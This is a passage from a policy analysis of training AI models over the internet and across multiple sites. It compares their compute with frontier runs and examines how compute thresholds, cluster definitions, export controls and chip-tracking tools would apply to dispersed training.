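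Unreliable chips are another reason to make chips less dependent on one another, though not necessarily to move them farther apart. Patel and colleagues explain that in standard synchronous training, one chip running 10% slow delays the entire run by 10%. The useful speed of ByteDance's chips fell from 40% to 30% of their rated maximum as slow ones accumulated, until engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run. In a cluster of a million chips, the same loss would be equivalent to leaving 250,000 idle, at a cost of over $10 billion. A complete failure can be worse, because every chip may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Decoupled DiLoCo limits this damage by letting each replica of the model continue training without the others.

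Epoch AI expects companies to build clusters above 10 gigawatts by linking sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Construction since that forecast is consistent with it, with two sites now above one gigawatt and none close to ten.

### When internet training would catch up

Internet training starts from much further back. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and internet training would catch up after

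log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI says five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. This difference matters little, and much less than small changes in the growth rates.

| Starting gap | Internet growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 20-fold | 5-fold | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 14-fold | 5-fold | 6.7 |
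| 1,000 | 10-fold | 5-fold | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 20-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.4 |

The third row is there because Epoch AI also says that internet runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020. Over five years, that would be 14-fold a year. The 20-fold rate could mean that the growth took only about four and a half years, or Epoch AI may have fitted a line through all the runs instead of comparing the first with the last. Either method gives an unreliable number with so few large runs.

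Growth in 2026 has so far been well below the trend. Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet with published results, used about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience 40B did the year before. A 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Covenant's successors have announced a trillion-parameter run, which would reach that figure if they trained the model on a trillion tokens. At the speed of Covenant's network, this would take 2.7 years, so they would need about ten times the hardware to finish in 100 days. Because a single project of that size would put growth back on trend, one slow year is weak evidence of a slowdown, and the growth rate itself is also unreliable.

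The frontier's growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models since early 2025. It also expects leading developers to have less room to expand within a few years, because they cannot keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever. If frontier runs then grew only as fast as the world's stock of chips did over the past year, as in the last row of the table, internet training would catch up sooner. But a chip shortage severe enough to slow OpenAI would presumably affect volunteer networks as well.

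Catching up after five years would also require around 300 million H100s per side, ten times the entire stock in mid-2026. The frontier would by then have grown 3,125-fold, to about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, and an H100 running at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed does about 5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, each side's hardware would cost about $10 trillion, or perhaps a quarter of that if prices kept falling at their long-run rate.

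Epoch AI did not expect training over the internet to catch up with frontier training this decade, mainly because it doubted that anyone could assemble the hardware. It estimated that existing networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It concluded that rapid growth could continue for three to six years.

That conclusion seems too generous. A network growing 20-fold a year would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. The figures of three and six years are based on the fourfold annual rate at which the gap closes, which would be right only if the upper limits themselves rose fivefold every year. If they don't, internet training would reach even the higher limit in 2028 and still be about 19 times behind a frontier that had kept growing.

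### Folding@home

The lower limit comes from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers donate computing time to simulate proteins. Its peak speed was 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, this gives

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI compares this amount of compute with what was used to train GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The amount is about 40 times what Covenant-72B used and about 4% of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

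Kryś and colleagues calculate that the project's 280,000 graphics chips did about 94% of this work and its 4.8 million ordinary processors did the rest. They warn against translating the 2 × 10^25 figure directly into AI training, because the work is so different. A volunteer's computer can simulate a protein for hours without exchanging data with any other, whereas training has to keep combining results from all the computers. But training can use less precise arithmetic, which the same chips do faster. The figure could therefore be several times too high or too low.

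Folding@home showed that hundreds of thousands of people will lend hardware, unpaid, to a cause they care about. But chips have improved so much since then that all this hardware was only about as fast as 4,000 H100s are in training. Colossus 2 is over 350 times as fast. Volunteers today own faster chips, but to match it, a similar campaign would still have to be far larger than the most successful one so far, and its members' machines would need enough memory to hold a useful part of a model.

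### Bitcoin

Paid networks can attract much more hardware than volunteer ones. Epoch AI bases its higher limit on the Bitcoin network, whose operators compete to solve mathematical puzzles for a reward. The network runs at 943 exahashes per second, and Epoch AI assumes equipment costs $30 million for each exahash per second, for a total of about $28 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI hardware, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

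The estimate still looks reasonable against 2026 costs. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. At that price, $30 billion buys around 930,000, which could perform 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they now use about that much compute, so a pool of hardware as valuable as Bitcoin's could in theory have matched them.

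Bitcoin's machines cannot train models because their chips can only solve Bitcoin's puzzles, but they show how much money a network with no central owner can attract. Investors have bought nearly $30 billion of this specialised equipment, partly because anyone can check a solved puzzle almost instantly and the network pays for it automatically. Covenant had to test samples of its participants' work to judge whether it had improved the model, which is slower and easier to cheat.

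The cost figure also indicates who these investors are. It comes from a filing by IREN, which runs industrial mining sites, and assumes $750,000 of building and electrical work per megawatt. At the efficiency IREN assumes, the whole network would draw about 14 gigawatts, so a megawatt of Bitcoin equipment costs about $2 million, compared with about $38 million at Colossus 2.

Bitcoin operators already have as much electricity as many of the largest AI sites combined, but they would need nearly 20 times as much capital per megawatt to use it for AI. If they raised that money, they would resemble a group of medium-sized data centre companies more than a crowd of volunteers.

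### Spare chips and their price

Networks that train AI over the internet could borrow idle chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI suggested in December 2025 that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips might stand idle for long periods, but demand has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were signing contracts for more capacity. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for generating text is growing much faster than supply. An owner who can rent chips out at a good price has less reason to lend them to a project that pays little or nothing.

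The price of computing power has fallen over the long run. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. Leading developers also stop using a chip design for frontier training about four years after its release, although the chips keep working. This could eventually supply networks that train models over the internet with cheap second-hand hardware, but leading developers would by then be using newer designs.

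Better methods for dispersed training won't necessarily close the gap either. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any that are useful to them, as Google DeepMind has done with the methods it developed. A network with a thousandth of the chips gains little on a competitor that uses the same method.

### Who could match last year's frontier

Matching a given year's frontier gets easier over time. By the calculation above, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents 100 days in a well-run cluster. That much hardware would cost around $3 billion at Colossus 2's rate. Covenant's chips ran at a smaller fraction of their rated 8-bit speed, so a similar network over the internet would need about 270,000 H100-equivalents, plus more to offset the penalty of having many replicas.

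At the end of 2025, owners outside the five largest held 29% of the stock of AI hardware, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Some of this belonged to SpaceXAI and other large companies, and much of it was in use. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough hardware to train a frontier model, even when each company's sites are counted together. That number is likely to grow if matching Grok 4 is enough to count as frontier, but to stay small if the standard is whatever the leading developers are training now.

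A government, a group of cloud companies or a very well-funded crypto network could therefore plausibly pool enough chips to match the frontier of 2025. Ordinary volunteers seem much less likely to manage it. But anyone with that much money could also put the chips in one building. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 85 megawatts, below the roughly 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI generally starts tracking a site.

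## What existing and proposed rules assume about location

An American executive order in force until January 2025 required the owner of a building with 100,000 H100-equivalents to report it, though Epoch AI might not notice such a building. An owner who split the same chips among several data centres might not have had to report any of them. Other rules apply to the total compute that goes into a model, to particular companies, or to chips that cross a border, rather than to individual buildings, so dispersing a training run affects them differently.

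### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, report incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the current text of *Article 51*, as given by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also add a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Article 51 contains nothing about where the chips are or how fast their links are.

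California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also applies regardless of where training takes place. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They have to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

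These laws depend on how officials count compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains that no agreed standard exists and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run. The EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The difference is large for reinforcement learning over the internet. In INTELLECT-2, a narrow count would leave out the roughly 80% of the work that scattered machines did.

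Dispersing a training run doesn't reduce the total compute it uses, and probably increases it, because training becomes less efficient with more replicas. A dispersed run would therefore reach a legal compute threshold with a slightly weaker model than a run in a single cluster would. None of the main runs over the internet has come close to the thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's, and even a trillion-parameter successor trained on a trillion tokens would stay below both.

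A regulator still has to find out how much compute a run used. This has been easy for runs over the internet because their organisers published the parameter and token counts, but openness was part of those projects' purpose. The leading companies publish less, and a group that dispersed its hardware to avoid attention would presumably publish nothing.

### Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster

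President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the training took place. It separately required anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set three conditions for a cluster. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links joined them. The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

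This is the clearest example of a rule built on communication limits. A cluster just large enough to require reporting could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about 40 days at a more realistic 30% of that speed. The two thresholds therefore matched well, as long as developers trained each model in one place.

A large company training across several sites would still have had to report most of its hardware. In Epoch AI's hypothetical network of 23 data centres, each site would have four to eight times the computing power that triggered a report. However, the government would have received 23 separate reports, with no requirement to disclose that the sites worked together. Sites below the reporting threshold would have been exempt, even if their combined computing power was far above it.

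The single-site condition also appeared in the order's provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report such customers if they trained large models with potentially dangerous cyber capabilities. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition, so a dispersed run of any size would have fallen outside the provision.

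The Commerce Department's draft reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), left out the earlier wording about a single data centre and raised the minimum link speed to 300 Gbit/s. It still referred to "data center networking", so it was unclear whether the rule covered links between sites. Link speed is also a poor test of whether sites are training one model together, because methods such as DiLoCo need only a small fraction of the bandwidth that plain data parallelism needs.

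President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized its rule. No US federal rule has since replaced the cluster definition.

### A treaty that would require concentration

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. Their treaty would start with the United States and China, with the goal of including every country.

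One proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit below what DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. An international technical body could order developers to pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

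Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work together on a task over a network. The last condition sets no maximum distance or minimum speed, so in theory it closes the gap the executive order left.

All four main internet runs used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they would have needed approval. A Covenant-72B peer with the minimum eight B200s would have counted as a cluster by itself. Pluralis-8B's contributors each had far less hardware, but their machines trained one model together and in total had roughly two and a half times the computing power of 16 H100s.

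However, the draft requires inspectors to be at "the training facility", and these runs had dozens or hundreds of locations, so there would have been no obvious place to send them. Read literally, this requirement would rule out internet training above 10^22 FLOP. The technical body would also keep a list of permitted training methods, including ways of dividing work among chips, and could leave low-communication methods off it.

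The executive order assumed concentrated hardware, whereas this draft treaty would require governments to concentrate it. They would have to move smaller clusters into monitored data centres and could not spread chips over more sites than inspectors can cover. A company could still train across several sites if it declared them all and stayed below the treaty's limit on training compute.

Enforcing the threshold would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think governments could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their own threshold is below 100 chips, and they say it may eventually have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

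### Duties on named companies

Governments can avoid thresholds by dealing directly with the companies they already know about. The Commerce Department did this in January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Later that year it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the executive order's thresholds.

The most recent example is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

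*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such commitments apply to the company regardless of how many sites it uses.

However, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, have not signed the accord. It also does not bind a group that forms to train a model over the internet. Lists of companies work well while only about a dozen companies can train a frontier model, and someone has to keep the lists up to date.

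### Export controls

American export controls on AI chips depend mainly on a chip's performance and its destination. The first version, from October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia could sell the H800, which had slower links, to Chinese customers such as DeepSeek. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition and relied on computing performance instead. Officials have since repeatedly changed which chips they allow into China, but the rules no longer rely on slow links to hold developers back.

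Kryś and colleagues defend the controls and suggest that governments extend them to networking equipment inside machines and to memory speed. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Ramiah and colleagues, who call the usefulness of limits on networking "increasingly questionable" because developers can now train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips.

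These views can be reconciled. DiLoCo and similar methods reduce traffic between replicas of the model, but the chips that share a replica still need fast links to one another. Controls on links inside a machine could therefore still slow developers, while controls on links between sites would achieve less. Pluralis's compressed pipeline is a partial exception because it splits a single replica among machines with ordinary internet connections.

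Export controls apply to a company's chips whichever site they go to. They also limit which chips potential contributors to a training run over the internet can buy in a restricted country. But if the organisers publish the finished model, anyone in that country can download it, just as they can download an open model from a single company.

### Which rules would still apply

The table applies each type of rule to a known company training at several sites and to many contributors training together over the internet.

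| Rule | Trigger | Known company, several sites | Many contributors over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Total training compute | Applies as it would to one site | Applies if the total is high enough, but responsibility may be unclear |
| Executive Order 14110's cluster rule (revoked) | Large cluster in one data centre | Applied separately to each site above the limit | Did not apply to small sites |
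| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents working together | Every site has to be declared | Applies, but inspectors would struggle to find the machines |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Covers all of a signatory's sites | Does not apply |
| Export controls | A chip's performance and destination | Apply to every chip | Apply to the chips, not to the finished model |

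Multi-site training by a known company raises few legal problems. Even the executive order's cluster rule, which was poorly suited to it, would have covered the largest sites. Training over the internet is harder to regulate, partly because someone must still be responsible for obeying a rule that applies to a training run.

### Who would be answerable

Under the AI Act, the duties fall on the model's provider, normally the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market. This makes the provider simple to identify when a company does its own training run, even on rented chips. For a consortium's model, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts between members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an unofficial summary of the Commission's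 guidance. A website that only hosts the model does not become its provider.

The coordinators of the training runs done over the internet so far are easy to identify. Covenant AI wrote the rules for Covenant-72B, changed the training schedule when too few peers took part, and reported the results. It would probably count as the provider, and its 70 or more peers would be more like suppliers. Prime Intellect and Pluralis had even more control over their runs.

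A run without a coordinator would be much harder to fit into this guidance. Strangers who join without permission may have no contracts with one another, and even if a regulator called them a consortium, it would have no one to write to. The Commerce Department's draft had the same weakness. It defined a company as any "organized group of persons", which could well include an internet collective, but it gave companies 30 days to answer detailed questions, and a loose group of contributors might have nobody who knew the answers.

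SB 53 would also require less of a collective than of a large company, even for training runs above 10^26 operations. A volunteer network with little revenue would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it would still have to report serious incidents.

### Who could stop a run

A government with the legal power could order a company to stop training. If the company refused, officials could turn to its cloud provider or cut the power to its sites. With plain data parallelism, closing one site would stall the whole run. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining replicas would carry on, so officials would have to close most or all sites. Closing two dozen large data centres is still manageable if they are all in one country, but harder if they are spread across several countries.

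The organisers of the main internet runs could have stopped them too. Covenant-72B's peers exchanged all their changes through Cloudflare's storage, and only Pluralis ran the first and last stages of its pipeline. Covenant's founder complained that a single party controlled the Bittensor network, but a regulator might welcome that control.

Kryś and colleagues worry about what happens if developers remove these central points. In a true peer-to-peer network, machines would find one another, check one another's work and reorganise themselves when some dropped out. A government would have to reach the participants one by one, including those in other countries, and the rest could continue without the ones it stopped.

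Governments face a milder version of this problem whenever a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. But Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users takes a lot of specialised hardware, most of it in data centres. A government can restrict that hardware even if it cannot delete the model. Companies are working on peer-to-peer networks that could also run such a model, and these would weaken the safeguard.

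### How much dispersal weakens compute governance

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball expected compute thresholds to become less useful, partly because of dispersed training. He also argued that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold, they miss capable models that developers have learned to train with less compute.

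Ball's point about dispersal applies mainly to rules that make data centres identify large customers. If each data centre checks only the computing on its own premises, nobody sees the whole run. This is a good objection to thresholds for individual facilities, but a threshold for the whole model, like the EU's, still covers the run. Ball did not expect the leading companies to hide their training, and thought training on millions of personal devices was unlikely.

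Ball's older objection seems more serious. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, developers could match a model three years later with a sixteenth of the compute. The article therefore recommends using a threshold as a first filter for closer scrutiny and updating it regularly. Ball would rather governments prepare for capable AI that they do not control.

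Transformer's 2025 analysis saw no pressing problem, mainly because so few companies own enough chips. It argued that cloud companies already collect data on how customers use their machines, and that sharing this data would expose any training run split among several of them. It also argued that connecting many small sites would take large fibre projects that are easy to spot. The fibre argument holds for plain data parallelism but not for methods that need only ordinary connections. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might remove the need for such projects.

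The argument about cloud companies depends on cooperation that governments would have to organise. Kryś and colleagues warn about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among providers to stay below reporting thresholds, much as money launderers split large deposits. They agree that shared information could help detect this, but think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that dispersed training could cross existing thresholds, though at a higher cost.

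Some critics reject compute governance altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. The actual rules apply only to specialised chips or to training runs that cost millions of dollars, and neither is ordinary computing yet. Mueller's argument would be stronger if hardware that people already own could train dangerous models. The same paper suggests that frontier runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if dispersed training continues to scale.

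Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that collective training would be less risky than training by today's companies because it would be transparent, many people would share in its governance, and access would be wider. He acknowledges, however, that no single party could halt a collectively trained model.

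The internet runs offer some support for the point about transparency, since outsiders know more about their compute than about the compute used for most frontier models. Shared governance is harder to assess. It could stop one company from misusing a powerful model, but contributors who thought a run had become dangerous would still need a way to make the others stop. Pluralis-8B did not test this, because Pluralis could have ended the run on its own.

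Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They list wider access and less concentrated power among its possible benefits, and suggest judging it by how much risk it adds to what already exists. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and adequate defences are available. It is well behind for now, with a gap of about a thousandfold in training compute.

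## Tools for overseeing dispersed training, and how well tested they are

Governments can rely on that gap only if they would notice it closing. Satellite imagery, the method outsiders use most, works best on very large sites. Other tools track chips, customers or staff, so they depend less on where the hardware is, but most are still proposals or small demonstrations.

### Satellite images and power records

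Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers study data centres from outside. They usually find a site through news reports, company announcements and local records. In satellite images they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

The cooling equipment is the most informative part, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and work out the IT power from the total. If they don't already know how many chips the site has, they calculate

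number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

where the overhead, often about 1.74, allows for everything else in the racks. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,200 watts would have about 48,000 of them.

For a Google building in Omaha, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, while a permit implied about 212. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison. It had used the same figures to adjust its model, so this is not a fully independent test. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error, as when Epoch AI first calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building at Microsoft's Wisconsin site.

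Power records provide a separate check. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need a permit for them, and the application lists the number of generators and the power each supplies. Figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building at Stargate Abilene, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Satellite images also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and finds that company statements did not always match the construction visible in the images. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips. Epoch AI's method supports this. It usually infers the type of chip from its estimates of what each company has bought,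 so its chip counts depend on sales data as well as images.

Epoch AI's data-centre hub has grown quickly, from 13 American sites at its start to 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says could together hold a lot of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists study also concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

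Researchers could track every site in Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site network this way, although images would not show that the sites were training one model. Training over the internet is too small to track this way. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, the 160 chips in a full round of Covenant-72B's training would have used about a third of a megawatt in total.

### Chip registries

A registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is supposed to be, from the factory until it is scrapped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, covers registries among many other ways rival states could check each other's compliance. The researchers suggest checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, possibly exempting people who own only a few. They expect this to work even if a developer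 spreads training over fairly small clusters, because officials would be tracking chips rather than looking for buildings.

Chips already in use are harder to include in a registry, since officials would have to establish who owns them and where they are. Today's records can fail badly. Epoch AI's work on smuggling cites reporting that suggests a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. An up-to-date registry might have revealed this apparent shortfall without an investigation by journalists.

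### Location checks based on signal delay

A registry contains only what owners have reported. A location check tests whether a chip could be where the registry puts it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a coded signature that proves which chip it is. The signal has to go both ways, so at the speed of light in fibre

greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

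A round trip of 5 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 500 kilometres. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. (An official who wanted a strict limit would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 750 kilometres.)

Suppose a chip registered in Malaysia responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds. The chip could be in Singapore, about 300 kilometres from the server, but not in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from it, because a round trip over that distance would take at least 15 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight fibre. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

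The location verification method that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes in *Location Verification for AI Chips* is far less precise than GPS, but IAPS considers it precise enough for export controls. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre anyway, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The evidence that location verification works is encouraging but limited. Engineers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Neither case shows how well the checks would work on millions of chips with thousands of owners. American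 authorities have also put physical trackers in some server shipments, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), but these track deliveries rather than chips in use.

IAPS has given two different estimates of the cost. The first is that a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The second, quoted by Transformer, is for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is only about what 400 H100-equivalents cost at Colossus 2.

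The most careful assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend signal-delay checks run from one central system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands, which amounts to a registry. They compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did (Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*). But they also warn that location checks have serious shortcomings that supporters have largely overlooked.

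The main limitation of location checks for overseeing dispersed training is that they don't show what a chip is computing or which other chips it is working with. Ten thousand chips in ten thousand offices could all be where their owners said they were and still be training one model. The checks help a government know who has the hardware, which is most useful when few people have enough of it to matter.

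### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill that would require such checks, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators were expected to include the bill in the annual defence act (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiations were still going on in mid-November.

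Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

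The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and the department could accept site audits instead of signal checks. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose a requirement. If Congress passed the bill this month, the first checks might not be required until the end of 2027.

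The requirement would also apply only to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so the requirement would not cover it. It is a tool against smuggling and would reveal little about a training run there.

### Limits on which chips can communicate

Governments could instead require chips that cannot join large groups. Heim and colleagues suggested exporting chips that can form high-speed connections with only a few others, so that customers could use them for modest jobs but not combine thousands for a frontier training run. They wrote in 2024 that no such chips existed, and none seem to have appeared since.

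The nearest precedent for limiting which chips can connect is the H800, used by DeepSeek, which had slower links but no such limit. Covenant-72B's participants needed fast links only among the eight chips in each server, so a limit would have to be very tight to affect a similar run. It would have more effect on training a frontier model in which each replica fills hundreds or thousands of chips.

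Existing chips have security features that could help oversee dispersed training. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Baker and colleagues describe how chips with these features could sign a record of the code and data used to train each model. Such a record would be equally useful whether the training took place at one site or fifty. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests in private. The pilot shows that the feature has a practical use, but all the participants were willing. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for use between rival states, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

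### Checks on cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are well placed to notice a large run. Heim and colleagues compare this kind of monitoring to the rules that make banks identify their customers. A provider already knows how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long, and how much internet traffic goes in and out, all without needing to read the customer's data.

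Network traffic can help distinguish training from other work. A cluster that serves users exchanges data with the internet constantly, whereas a cluster that trains a model usually reads data stored on site. That distinction assumes the whole run is in one place. Sites that train a model together must also exchange updates, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that providers could look for this by monitoring how much data a group of chips sends and to which addresses.

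Cloud providers would also have to pool their records to recognise a training run split among them. Banks offer a precedent for identifying customers, but nobody has published a test in which several cloud companies recognised a single training run this way. The approach is plausible, but its error rates are unknown. It would also miss chips that contributors own themselves.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

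Large projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. Developers listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. People can report a violation wherever the chips are, and spreading a run over more sites may even make a report more likely, because more people have to know about the run.

The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act without opposition on 20 May 2026. It would create a Commerce Department programme to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). Informants would receive 10% to 30% of any fine the government collected (*US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026)). Under the House version as introduced, only fines above $1 million would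 qualify, so the smallest reward would be about $100,000. Non-US citizens could also claim rewards, and employees would be legally protected from retaliation (PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

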